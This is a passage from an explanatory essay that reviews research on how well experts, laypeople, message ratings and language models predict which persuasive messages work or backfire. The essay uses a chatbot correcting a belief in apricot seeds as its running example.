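If the true effects of the articles vary with an SD of 0.1, the measured effects would have an SD of about $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.32^2} \approx 0.33$, most of it noise. Even perfect forecasts would then correlate with the measured effects at only about $0.1/0.33 \approx 0.30$. The forecasts are also noisy, because only about ten people from each group scored each article. If noise makes up half of the variance in their average scores, the expected correlation falls to about 0.21. With 60 articles, a correlation must reach about 0.25 to be statistically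 significant, so the test could easily miss a real ability to rank the articles. The researchers adjusted for readers' earlier beliefs, which would reduce the noise somewhat, but probably not enough to solve the problem.

The choice of articles makes the test harder still, because the first raters had already picked out the 60 that seemed most likely to persuade an opposed reader. That probably left smaller differences for the later forecasters to detect. The researchers had dropped the articles that looked least promising before the experiment began, so nobody knows whether those would have backfired, and people might still be good at recognising an article that would drive sceptics away.

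## How well experts, laypeople and language models forecast message effects

Testing whether people can pick the better of two messages takes many more readers per message than the climate experiment had. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, using 172 messages on 21 issues, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt, from sources like voter guides and politicians' social media accounts. In one message, the Marijuana Policy Project cited a poll in which 66% of Americans supported making marijuana legal for adults.

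To measure the messages' effects, the researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people either to read messages on three issues or to read none, then asked for their opinions, which produced 67,215 observations. They next asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict those effects, and both groups did barely better than chance. The practitioners worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups, and 91% of them said they were directly involved in developing messages, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

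### How well could a perfect forecaster do?

A forecast can be wrong about the size of an effect or about which message works better. Members of the public misjudged size by more than practitioners did, because they overestimated how easily people are persuaded. Once Broockman and colleagues adjusted for this, the practitioners did not predict meaningfully better than the public. Highly experienced practitioners and self-described experts on an issue did no better either.

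One way to score the ordering is to take pairs of messages and count how often a forecaster picks the one with the larger measured effect. Random guessing would average 50%. As with the climate articles, even a forecaster who knew the true effects would score below 100% because of chance errors in the measurements. The shortfall would be larger for messages whose true effects are closer together.

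In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) measured how much the effects of political advertisements differ, using an archive of 146 experiments in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. In the 2018 races for Congress and other offices, the average advertisement shifted vote choice by 2.3 percentage points, and the true effects of different advertisements had an SD of 1.5 points. In 2020, the average effect was 1.2 points (SD 0.5) in those races and 0.8 points (SD 0.3) in the presidential race. Even the largest of these SDs is only about 0.03 SD of the outcome. Differences this small can matter to a campaign that shows an advertisement to millions of people, but they are very hard for a forecaster to detect.

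Suppose the 172 political messages differed by as much as the 2018 advertisements did. The experiment had at most about 390 observations per message, so each measured effect had a standard error of at least 0.05 SD, unless the researchers reduced it by using what people believed beforehand. A perfect forecaster's correlation with the measured effects would then be

$$r = \frac{0.03}{\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.05^2}} \approx 0.51$$

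If the effects and errors follow bell curves, the share of pairs in which this forecaster picks the measured winner is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi} \approx 0.67$$

So a forecaster who knew the true effects would score 67%. One whose forecasts correlate at 0.3 with the true effects has some skill but would score about 55%, which looks much like guessing.

The messages may have differed more than that, because they were about policies. The typical effect Coppock found on policy opinions was around five points, about twice the effect of the average 2018 advertisement on votes. With double the spread, a perfect forecaster would score 78% and the moderately skilled one 57%. Either way, the poor results are consistent with modest skill but not with the reliable instinct that campaigns pay consultants for.

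Better theories of persuasion might not improve forecasts much. Hewitt and colleagues coded the advertisements for features that scholars and campaigners think matter, such as a negative tone, new facts, appeals to emotion and testimonials from ordinary people. Campaigners also worried about "pushy" advertisements that tell viewers what to think, a concern consistent with reactance theory. The researchers found at best limited support for any of these ideas, and features associated with larger effects in 2018 often were not in 2020.

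### Forecasts that are too large

In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, Dimant, Clemente and colleagues (2022) asked 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople to predict the effects of seven messages encouraging Americans to wear masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. The messages included appeals to patriotism, scientific evidence and the economy. An earlier experiment with 4,931 people had measured how each message affected attitudes, intentions, whether people signed a pledge and whether they shared it. The experiment reported results separately for Democrats and Republicans, so each forecaster had 56 effects to predict, on a scale from −1 to +1 standard deviation.

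The experiment found no evidence that any of the messages worked. The forecasters were too optimistic, especially about Democrats, for whom they predicted effects 0.28 SD larger on average than for Republicans. Academics and practitioners made smaller errors than laypeople. But when nearly every true effect is close to zero, a forecaster can score well by predicting small effects, without knowing which message is best.

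Dimant and colleagues report a very weak correlation between forecasts and results. When a person forecast an effect 1 SD larger for one message than for another, the measured effect was only 0.03 SD larger on average. Across all 56 results, the correlation between the average forecast and the measured effect was −0.03. Across the 28 results for Democrats, it was −0.63, meaning that forecasters tended to predict larger effects where the measured effects were smaller. Those 28 results are not independent tests, because they come from only seven messages, each measured in four ways. Even so, the forecasts do not seem to be a useful guide.

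The same people were good at predicting the attitudes and behaviour of Americans who saw no special message. The correlation between their average forecasts and the results was 0.82. A rater may likewise know a lot about what believers in apricot seeds think but very little about how a correction would change their views.

Forecasts can overstate effects so much that predicting no effect would be at least as accurate. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) describes a test of 53 schemes to get members of a gym chain to exercise more. Ninety practitioners from behavioural science companies predicted how many extra weekly visits each scheme would produce, and they did no better than a "null model" that predicted zero for all of them. For example, if a scheme added 0.1 visits a week, someone who forecast 0.4 would be right that it helps but off by 0.3,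 while a forecast of zero would be off by only 0.1.

In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, forecasters were far too optimistic about a trial that found no effects, and information about a pilot made little difference to their forecasts. Self-declared experts in the area were particularly resistant to news that the treatment was ineffective.

This optimism seems to be the opposite of the error with the climate articles, where sceptics were too pessimistic about fellow sceptics. People may overestimate how far a message will move others, in whichever direction they expect. That would explain both errors, but none of these studies tests it directly. If so, someone who expects a correction to backfire could be wrong about the direction, and the change will probably be smaller than they expect.

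### Averaging many forecasts

The results look much better in DellaVigna and Pope's *Predicting Experimental Results* (2016). DellaVigna and Pope paid online workers to do an effortful task and varied the motivation, such as the payment or a comparison with other workers, with about 550 people in each condition. They showed 208 academic experts the results of three conditions and asked them to forecast the average score in 15 others.

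The experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Its error was 5% of the average score, compared with 8% for the individual forecasts. Averaging the forecasts of five experts gave much of the benefit.

Averaging helps because people's separate mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose every forecaster shares an error of $b$ and also makes an individual error with an SD of $s$. If the individual errors are independent, the average of $n$ forecasts has an expected squared error of

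$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

With $b$ = 0.1 SD and $s$ = 0.3 SD, the typical error (the square root of this figure) is about 0.32 SD for one forecast, 0.17 SD for the average of five, and 0.10 SD for the average of a hundred. Adding forecasters can't bring it below 0.10 SD, because they all share that part of the error. Averaging the climate sceptics' forecasts therefore couldn't have removed their shared pessimism, and averaging didn't help with the mask messages either.

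In DellaVigna and Pope's study, non-experts (undergraduates, business students and online workers) made larger errors than the academics, mainly because they misjudged the overall level of effort, but they ranked the 15 conditions just as well. The typical individual's ranking had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true ranking, which corresponds to putting roughly 64% of pairs in the right order. The average forecasts had a correlation of about 0.8, which corresponds to roughly 80% of pairs. The online workers' average reached 0.95, compared with 0.83 for the academics.

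Several differences may explain why these forecasters did so much better than the political practitioners. The experiment had more people per condition, but not enough to account for the whole gap. The conditions were probably easier to tell apart, since they ranged from cash payments to purely psychological encouragement, whereas the political messages were all short texts on familiar issues. The three sample results also gave forecasters an idea of the scale. The best figures are for averages across forecasters, while someone who rates a chatbot's reply usually does so alone. Choosing between the plain and softened apricot replies is more like the political task, because both replies deliver the same correction in different words.

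In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) covered a much wider range of research. They analysed all 100 projects that researchers posted between 2020 and 2024 on a website for collecting predictions, with 53,298 forecasts in total and results for 66 projects. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was quite predictive of the real effect. It makes sense that forecasts are more informative when the treatments range from cash to text messages than when they are all paragraphs about marijuana.

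Because the forecasts contain information but are too large, DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking them. In posts about the research, Vivalt suggests cutting the effect sizes by about half. A forecast of +0.30 SD would become +0.15. But halving a forecast of −0.30 gives −0.15, which is still backfire. Statisticians often shrink estimates towards a typical result instead of towards zero:

$$\text{adjusted forecast} = m + k(f - m)$$

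Here $f$ is the original forecast, $m$ is the typical effect of similar messages and $k$ is the weight the forecast deserves. Suppose corrections usually improve belief by 0.4 SD and a rater's past record justifies a weight of 0.25. If the rater forecasts −0.3 SD, the adjusted forecast is 0.4 + 0.25 × (−0.7), or about +0.23 SD, so the correction is still expected to help, though considerably less than usual.

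### Who forecasts best?

Knowing a subject well seems to do little to improve forecasts. In DellaVigna and Vivalt's data, academics were more accurate than non-academics, but expertise in the field of the study made no difference. DellaVigna and Pope found that accuracy did not improve with academic rank, citations or having written about the topic. If anything, full professors did slightly worse than assistant professors. The experts had expected the most cited researchers to be the best forecasters.

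In one exception, *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026) asked 127 professional economists and 6,200 German households to forecast the results of an education policy experiment with 3,133 participants. The economists predicted both average outcomes and treatment effects far more accurately. Some of their advantage may come from a better sense of how large such numbers usually are, because households did better when the researchers gave them a well-calibrated starting figure. Structured reasoning and payment for accuracy also helped, but the households remained well behind the economists.

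Someone's accuracy on earlier forecasts is a more promising guide to how well they will forecast. DellaVigna and Pope used accuracy on one condition to predict accuracy on the rest, and this worked well, especially among non-experts. The top fifth of students selected this way beat the academics by 15%. DellaVigna and Vivalt also found that people who did well on one study tended to do well on others. A rater can build such a record only by learning the outcome of each forecast, which the rater in the apricot case never does.

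Among DellaVigna and Vivalt's forecasters, more confident people were less accurate, although each person's more confident forecasts tended to be slightly more accurate than that person's other forecasts. Vivalt attributes the first result to overconfident people. Suppose Ben is always 80% or 90% sure and typically misses by about 0.3 SD, while Ana is only 30% or 40% sure and misses by about 0.1 SD. Even if each is slightly more accurate when surer than usual, the more confident forecasts will be less accurate when the two sets are combined, because Ben made them.

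DellaVigna and Pope found that, among doctoral students, business students and online workers, those who expected to get more forecasts right made smaller errors in forecasting the size of effects. But their confidence barely predicted how well they ranked the conditions. A rater's certainty that a message will backfire may reflect the rater more than the message.

### Language models as forecasters

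Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, had GPT-4 forecast the results of a large study on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, about the same as the 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. The correlation for the older GPT-3.5 was only 0.07.

In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) assembled 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. They asked GPT-4 how a representative range of Americans would respond to the materials in each condition, and used the difference between the simulated answers as the forecast. These forecasts were strongly correlated with the real effects and about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. They did well even on studies that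 had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't simply have remembered the results.

The researchers also tested forecasts of 606 effects from 15 megastudies, very large experiments that compare many interventions at once. The correlations were lower for these studies, but comparable to those of pooled experts. Megastudies often compare many solutions to the same problem, which may make the effects harder to tell apart.

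Like people, GPT-4 overestimated the effects. In a commentary on the study, Bickley, a researcher at the Queensland University of Technology, points out that the effects it predicted were about twice as large as the real ones. Bickley also notes that combining the model's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone. This may be because people and models make partly different mistakes, some of which cancel out when their forecasts are averaged.

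Newer models have become much better at estimating the size of effects. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans that researchers had registered before running their studies and asked them to forecast each effect directly. To reduce the chance that models had memorized the answers, Vivalt used results released after each model's training data ended and removed studies whose findings had become public earlier. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations.

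If all the effects are tiny, even always predicting zero gives a small error, so Vivalt compared the forecasts with that baseline. The comparison uses mean squared error, which squares each error before averaging and so gives large errors the most weight.

| Forecast for the 21 papers | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predict zero | 0.040 |
| Predict the average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
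| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

GPT-6 Astra's forecasts had roughly half the error of always predicting an effect of zero. Some of the remaining error was chance error in the studies, which no forecaster could have predicted. Where Vivalt could subtract this chance error, GPT-6 Astra's error was 0.0145, compared with 0.0383 for always predicting zero, a reduction of more than 60%.

The forecasts were also close to the right scale. The line of best fit between GPT-6 Astra's forecasts and the results had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would mean that the forecasts needed no shrinking. The models' stated uncertainty was fairly accurate too. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and the ranges from five of the six models did so between 75% and 83% of the time. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors, so a model's stated uncertainty was more useful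 than human confidence had been in DellaVigna and Vivalt's data.

Most of these studies were randomised trials of economic interventions, such as different pricing schemes in a shop, rather than tests of one paragraph against another. A median error of 0.053 SD is excellent for such trials, but it is larger than the typical difference between two campaign advertisements in 2018. A model could therefore predict a correction's approximate effect very well and still be unreliable at predicting which of two versions would work better.

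### Objections to the evidence on models

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, argue that a model can appear to match human results without responding to the message at all. They reanalysed GPT-4's forecasts for 156 comparisons from Ashokkumar and colleagues' archive, and counted a match when they could be reasonably sure that the forecast lay within 0.20 SD of the human effect. GPT-4 matched 58 comparisons. A forecast of zero matched 72, including 42 of those 58, because many of the human effects were close to zero.

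The remaining 16 matches, where GPT-4 passed and a forecast of zero failed, are better evidence. Shao and colleagues calculate that a model that ignored the messages would have produced only about 1.6 such matches. GPT-4's forecasts therefore contained some information about the messages' effects, as their correlation of 0.81 with the measured effects also suggests.

Despite that high correlation, GPT-4's squared error was only 10% lower than if it had always predicted zero, mainly because it exaggerated the effects. A forecast of 0.20 SD for a true effect of 0.10 SD misses by as much as a forecast of zero. When Shao and colleagues rescaled each study's forecasts by a factor estimated from the other studies, the reduction in squared error rose to 66%.

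Rescaling works only if a model keeps overestimating effects by a similar amount, and newer models may not. Shao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to simulate two experiments that told people what others think about climate change. On one measure, real participants' beliefs about other people shifted by 0.351 SD, but simulated participants' shifted by only 0.065 SD, so halving the forecast would have made it worse.

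Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, object instead that realistic answers don't guarantee accurate effects. They had three small, older models simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment with 11 climate messages and exercises. The simulated answers and the predictions of simple regressions both missed people's real answers by around 25 points out of 100. But when estimating effects, the models missed by about 9 points and the regressions by a little over 4. The comparison favours the regressions, because the researchers had fitted them to human data. Still, it shows the same gap as the mask study, in which people could forecast Americans' existing attitudes but not how messages would change them.

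Li and Ji then rewrote three of the interventions to remove or reverse their persuasive force. The forecasts for beliefs and policy support generally moved in the matching direction, but the forecasts for climate-friendly actions rose and fell without a clear pattern. The simulations also overstated the link between belief and action. Belief in climate change correlated with taking action at 0.39 in the simulations, compared with only 0.11 among real participants. A model that overestimates how closely people's actions follow their beliefs could easily predict that a corrected user will throw the apricot seeds away.

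Predicting backfire requires more than recognising which side a message supports. A model that lowers its forecast of climate concern when the message is changed to oppose climate action is predicting ordinary persuasion.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios and found that models' ratings then agreed less with people's. Models may therefore have trouble with the small differences in wording that distinguish a blunt correction from a tactful one. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments and reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which an effect depends on something else, such as who the person is. A correction that helps most people but backfires among committed believers in natural medicine would be an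 interaction.

Predicting how one particular person will respond is even harder. Some researchers build "digital twins", AI agents modelled on real individuals, but Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports that these don't yet reproduce the views of the people they copy. A model that predicts the average reader's response well may still fail to predict whether a particular user will hold their original view more strongly.

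### How many of the effects were negative?

Predicting backfire requires identifying the rare messages that cause it, and none of this evidence shows how well people or models do that. Suppose 95 of 100 corrections help and 5 backfire. A forecaster who always predicts that a correction will help is right 95% of the time but misses all five backfires. A second forecaster predicts ten backfires and is right about three of them. With two missed backfires and seven false alarms, the second forecaster is right only 91% of the time, despite identifying three backfires that the first missed.

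A high correlation can hide the same weakness, since it doesn't require getting the directions right.

Negative effects seem to be scarce in most of this research. If the true effects of Hewitt and colleagues' advertisements follow a bell curve, the averages and standard deviations imply that about 6% of the advertisements in the 2018 races moved voters in the unintended direction, and 1% or fewer in 2020. Vivalt coded the economic results so that positive numbers meant good outcomes, and found relatively few negative results and few negative forecasts. Most of the mask messages' effects couldn't be distinguished from zero, and neither the scientists nor the laypeople had expected the messages to fail or backfire. DellaVigna and Pope asked for scores under different kinds of motivation, so their forecasters never had to predict whether a motivation would do worse than none.

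The overall results for Broockman and colleagues' 172 messages and Ashokkumar and colleagues' 469 effects also don't show whether forecasters can predict backfire, because each combines every kind of effect in one score. In an archive of experiments, a negative effect doesn't always mean backfire, because an experiment may compare two messages with each other rather than comparing one message with no message.

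Ashokkumar and colleagues did run one test that involved harm. According to Bickley, they checked whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID-19. This is useful for spotting dangerous content, but a post that argues against vaccines and lowers intentions has had its intended effect, whereas Trump's endorsement backfired because it lowered intentions to get the vaccine it recommended.

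People often predicted that the climate articles would backfire. Because the articles had no negative average effect, these forecasts show that people can raise false alarms, but we can't tell from them whether the same people would foresee a real backfire.

Researchers can't count every negative measurement as backfire, because chance error can make a helpful message look harmful. If all 172 political messages truly improved opinions by 0.05 SD, and the experiment measured each effect with a standard error of 0.05 SD, about 27 of the measured effects (16%) would still be negative. A forecaster who correctly predicted that all 172 would help would then seem to have missed about 27 backfires.

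A fair test therefore needs many reversals as clear as those caused by Trump's and Obama's endorsements. With only five, a forecaster who predicted three would have an observed detection rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95%.

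## Whether ratings of persuasiveness track actual persuasion

Designers of health campaigns show draft messages to people like the intended audience, ask how persuasive each one seems, and keep the drafts with the highest scores. They seldom ask for numerical forecasts. A rater who compares two chatbot replies has a similar task. Researchers have long disagreed about whether the highest-scoring drafts persuade best, partly because many of them overlooked a statistical point.

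### Rating the message, oneself or other people

*Developing Tobacco Risk Communications for Young Adults Susceptible to Dual Use* is a typical example. Raters scored candidate warnings about smoking and vaping for perceived effectiveness and for reactance. A plain statement that both habits raise the risk of heart disease averaged 4.06 for effectiveness against smoking. A warning about memory loss that opened with "Can't find your keys?" averaged 3.56 and provoked more reactance (2.47 versus 1.78). A designer using these scores would choose the heart disease warning without knowing whether either warning makes people less likely to smoke.

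*Incremental criterion validity of message perceptions and effects perceptions* (Baig, Noar and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes rating questions about the message itself from questions about its effect on the rater. Six of its questions are about the message, including "This message is powerful" and "This message is worth remembering". The questions about effect include "This message discourages me from wanting to smoke".

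Other questions are about how someone else would respond. In *Exploring the Interplay Between Message Format, Need for Cognition and Personal Relevance*, raters said whether inactive people their own age would become more active after reading a leaflet, and whether it would help convince their friends and family. *The doctor knows or the evidence shows*, an experiment on vaccinating children against COVID-19, used a single score for how well a quotation would persuade both the rater and other parents. A parent who found the quotation convincing but thought it would not persuade other parents could get the same middling score as a parent who thought it would mildly persuade everyone.

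Raters who are asked about "people" must decide which people to consider. In *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2008), Dillard and Ye asked 155 students and 100 members of the public whom they had in mind while judging messages, and most named more than one person or group. Raters who had more people or groups in mind also gave higher ratings.

The rater in the apricot case probably doesn't eat the seeds, so "this reply would make me stop" hardly applies. The rater can still judge how good the reply is and predict how it would affect a stranger who believes in the seeds.

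### Evidence in favour of ratings

The figure that supporters of ratings cite most comes from a meta-analysis by Dillard, Weber and Vail, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007). Across 40 results, perceived effectiveness had a correlation of 0.41 with people's attitudes. This is larger than the raw correlation, because the researchers corrected it for random error in both measures. The standard correction is

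$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_P R_A}}$$

where $R_P$ and $R_A$ are the reliabilities of the ratings and of the attitude measure, from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). If both were 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.33 would become 0.41.

Baig and colleagues looked at behaviour as well. For three weeks, smokers near San Francisco carried cigarette packs with added messages, either about chemicals in the smoke or, for the control group, about littering. At the end, 703 of them rated the messages and reported their behaviour. Those who thought the messages affected them more also reported more attempts to quit and more cigarettes stubbed out early or skipped. Ratings of the message itself were mainly associated with how much attention people had paid to it. But the researchers collected both the ratings and the reports at the same visit, and a smoker who has just tried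 to quit may rate the message more highly because of that.

In a later trial, researchers collected ratings before measuring persuasion. In 2021, they recruited 1,514 American adolescents who vaped or were open to trying it, and randomly assigned them to see advertisements from a national anti-vaping campaign or neutral videos on subjects such as how manufacturers make vapes. The adolescents rated what they saw each week for three weeks. At the end, those who had seen the advertisements were less open to vaping than those who had seen the neutral videos (2.18 on a four-point scale, against 2.36). They had also given higher ratings in the first week, especially when rating the effect on themselves (3.89 out of 5, against 2.91). Adolescents who gave higher first-week ratings were less open to vaping later.

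The ratings distinguished campaign advertisements from videos about manufacturing, which isn't a hard test. A campaign designer has to choose between advertisements, and the trial included two sets of them. The adolescents rated the advertisements about damage to health above those about addiction (3.99 against 3.80), but openness to vaping differed by only 0.05 points between the groups that saw each set, which could easily be chance.

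Researchers also disagree about whether good ratings lead to persuasion or persuasion leads to good ratings. Dillard, Shen and Vail analysed five data sets in *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* (2007), and in all five the model in which good ratings lead to persuasion fitted better than the reverse. Zhao, Delahanty and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived message effectiveness and campaign-targeted beliefs*, found evidence from youth tobacco prevention that ratings and beliefs influence each other. If existing beliefs raise ratings, a high rating partly reflects what the rater already believed.

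### Persuaded people and persuasive messages

In 2018, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between two messages that had both ratings and measured effects. The higher-rated message was also more persuasive in 58% of them, which was not significantly different from the 50% expected by chance. If the comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 66%.

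As with the political messages, chance errors in the experiments would keep even perfect raters below 100%. If those errors limited perfect raters to 75%, a score of 58% would be about a third of the way from guessing to that limit, so the review doesn't rule out some skill. But O'Keefe also found that, across 35 studies, the average correlation between messages' rank in the ratings and their rank in measured persuasion was −0.05, which is essentially zero.

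Ratings can correlate with attitudes at 0.41 and still be a poor guide to which message is better. According to O'Keefe, this is because the 0.41 is a correlation across people. Someone who rates a message highly tends to have a more favourable attitude afterwards than someone who rates it poorly. A designer needs the correlation across messages, where each message contributes one average rating and one average effect, and that can't be inferred from the correlation across people. O'Keefe admits to having confused the two in the 2018 review.

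Ratings of a reply's persuasiveness can differ from how much it changes people's beliefs. In an invented example, six people who believe in apricot seeds each read one reply, rate its persuasiveness from 0 to 10, and then report their belief again.

| Reply | Ratings from its three readers | Average rating | Fall in belief, same order | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softened | 5, 7, 9 | 7 | 0.1, 0.6, 1.1 | 0.6 |
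| Plain | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 | 1.0 |

For both the softened and the plain reply, readers who rated the reply higher changed their minds more, and the correlation within each group is 1. Across all six readers, the correlation is 0.54, higher than the figure in the meta-analysis. But the softened reply has the higher average rating and the smaller effect, so anyone who used the ratings to choose between the replies would pick the weaker correction.

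If the softened reply's pleasant tone adds two points to every reader's rating, its average rating rises by two points, but the correlation between its readers' ratings and how much it persuaded them does not change.

O'Keefe also suggests why the correlation across people is usually positive. Smokers who are already thinking of quitting find anti-smoking advertisements convincing and are more likely to quit later, while committed smokers find them stupid and carry on smoking. Ratings would then predict quitting even if the advertisements did nothing. Several findings fit this account. Smokers who have tried to quit before, or who smoke less, tend to rate anti-smoking messages higher. People who have already had the HPV vaccine rate messages promoting it higher, and people who drink more often think more highly of beer advertisements.

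On this account, a rater's low score for the plain apricot reply may reflect the rater's own beliefs. Someone who half believes in natural cures might call the reply unconvincing, and an oncologist might call it excellent, though neither knows how it affects the user.

### The defenders' reply

In defense of ratings, Davis and Duke (2018) argue in *Evidence of the real-world effectiveness of public health media campaigns* that the success of real campaigns reinforces the value of ratings in planning them. But a campaign's success doesn't show that ratings improved it, because the rejected drafts were never broadcast and might have worked just as well.

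Others blame the questions, because many studies have mixed ratings of the message with ratings of its effect on the rater. Ratings of effect did better among both the San Francisco smokers and the adolescents, which is a sensible reason to prefer them. But most of this evidence is again correlations across people, so it can't show that questions about effects rank messages any better.

A stronger reply uses one group's average ratings to predict how individuals respond. In a 2013 experiment by Bigsby, Cappella and Seitz, each participant watched four anti-smoking advertisements chosen at random from a set of 100, then reported intentions to quit. The group's average ratings predicted those individual intentions. A smoker's own readiness to quit can't explain this, because it barely affects the group's average. O'Keefe objects that the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of any single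 advertisement, because participants saw four before answering. But the advertisements were assigned at random, so if people who saw higher-rated ones reported stronger intentions to quit, the ratings must have contained some information about the advertisements. Someone relying on the ratings could still often choose the worse of two similar drafts.

Cappella has continued to develop the method. *Reliable, valid and efficient evaluation of media messages* (Kim and Cappella, 2019) sets out a protocol for testing messages before a campaign.

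Designers can avoid the argument over ratings by giving each draft to a different random group and asking people about the subject, for example whether they intend to quit, instead of about the draft. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared results from 317 studies covering 22 ways of varying a message. The relative effectiveness of the versions was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Testing drafts this way costs more than collecting ratings, because it takes many readers to detect small differences between drafts.

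### What a low rating says about backfire

All of this research concerns which message works better. It provides much less evidence about whether a message does harm, because the usual scales can't record harm. Someone who strongly disagrees that "This message discourages me from wanting to smoke" may have been unmoved or may now want a cigarette more than before, and the rating would be the same in either case. Forecasting backfire requires a scale that includes negative effects, like the −10 to +10 scale that the climate forecasters used.

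People have nevertheless used ratings to look for backfire. *Avoiding the boomerang* (Fishbein and colleagues, 2002) is about pretesting anti-drug advertisements before a national campaign. A very low rating could be a good reason to look at an advertisement again, but showing that the advertisement would make drug use more likely requires measuring its effect against an untreated group.

Low ratings may also reflect annoyance. In *An experimental study of messages communicating potential harms of electronic cigarettes*, 2,249 people saw one of four messages or none. The message about "big tobacco" provoked the most reactance and had the lowest average rating for perceived effectiveness (5.7, compared with 6.7 for a message about formaldehyde). An annoying message can still persuade, though. In the experiment on alcohol and cancer, the wording that annoyed people more also persuaded them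 more, so raters who marked it down for being irritating would have rejected the more persuasive version.

### Thinking that other people are easier to sway

Another problem for raters who judge the effect on strangers is the third-person effect, the belief that messages influence other people more than oneself. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named it in 1983. For example, someone might think that an advertisement won't work on them but will work on everybody else.

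If raters simply scale up their own reaction to predict other people's, the third-person effect makes a forecast larger without changing its direction. Suppose a rater thinks that the plain apricot reply would lower their own belief by 0.5 points, and that other people are twice as easy to influence. They would forecast a fall of 1.0 point for the user, which is too optimistic if anything. A rater who expects their own belief to rise by 0.2 points would forecast a rise of 0.4. The effect might therefore help to explain why forecasts of message effects are usually too large, but it wouldn't by itself explain why anybody predicts backfire.

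The predicted direction of a message's effect can change if raters think other people respond to different things than they do. In *A Cognitive Toolbox for Persuasion*, Garcia-Marques and Loureiro asked people how persuasive they considered features such as argument quality, expertise and the attractiveness of the source, both for themselves and for others. A rater who believes that they go by the evidence while other people go by tone would expect a blunt, well-supported correction to persuade them but not the user. If the rater also thinks that a blunt tone makes other people defensive enough to outweigh the evidence, they would predict that the correction will backfire.

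The third-person effect also tends to weaken or reverse for messages that people think it is sensible to follow, such as safety advice. When it reverses, people think they respond more than others do. A rater who thinks this way would underestimate how much the user will learn from a warning about cyanide, and might predict no effect at all. The moderates and advocates made a similar prediction about climate sceptics, but they judged only imagined readers, so their answers can't show whether they expected those readers to respond differently from themselves.

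### Scoring what a text contains

Raters may be more useful when they judge what a text says than when they predict how readers will react. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) measured in experiments how headlines about COVID-19 vaccines changed people's intentions to get vaccinated. They also asked ordinary people to judge what each headline conveyed, including how strongly it suggested that the vaccine could harm someone's health. These judgments helped predict which headlines lowered intentions, and the researchers used the relationship to estimate the effects of thousands of Facebook links they had not tested. An accurate report of a rare death after vaccination could score high on suggested harm, so checking headlines only for accuracy would have missed some that lowered intentions.

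In this method, a crowd of raters judges what a headline conveys, and experiments measure how that affects readers, so no rater has to guess how a stranger will respond. But most of the harm in this case came from ordinary persuasion rather than backfire. The method has not yet had a comparable test on corrections that push readers towards the claim they refute.

Predicting persuasiveness from a message's features works only if the link between them holds for new messages. In a review of meta-analyses, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) write that designers would ideally know which choices dependably make a large difference to persuasiveness, but such choices are hard to find. Features associated with stronger political advertisements in 2018 often weren't in 2020. Controlling language reliably annoys people but seems to reduce persuasion only a little.

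Raters could probably agree on whether each apricot reply mentions cyanide, orders the user to stop or casts doubt on the danger. They wouldn't need to like the reply or imagine the user's reaction to do this. A developer would still need experiments on corrections to find out how much weight, if any, to give each feature.

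## Expected and actual reactions to honest conversation

Correcting a chatbot user is more like giving a friend unwelcome news than planning a campaign. Psychologists have compared how people expect such conversations to go with how they actually go, and found that people are usually too pessimistic. But most of this research measured whether people enjoyed the conversation or stayed on good terms, so it is better evidence about whether honesty hurts feelings than about how it affects false beliefs.

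### Being honest with friends and partners

Levine and Cohen (2018), in *You can handle the truth*, randomly assigned people to spend three days being completely honest, being kind or paying attention to how they communicated. Others only imagined doing so. People expected honesty to make them less happy than kindness would and to strain their relationships. Honesty was more pleasant and brought people closer than they had predicted, and it did less harm to their relationships.

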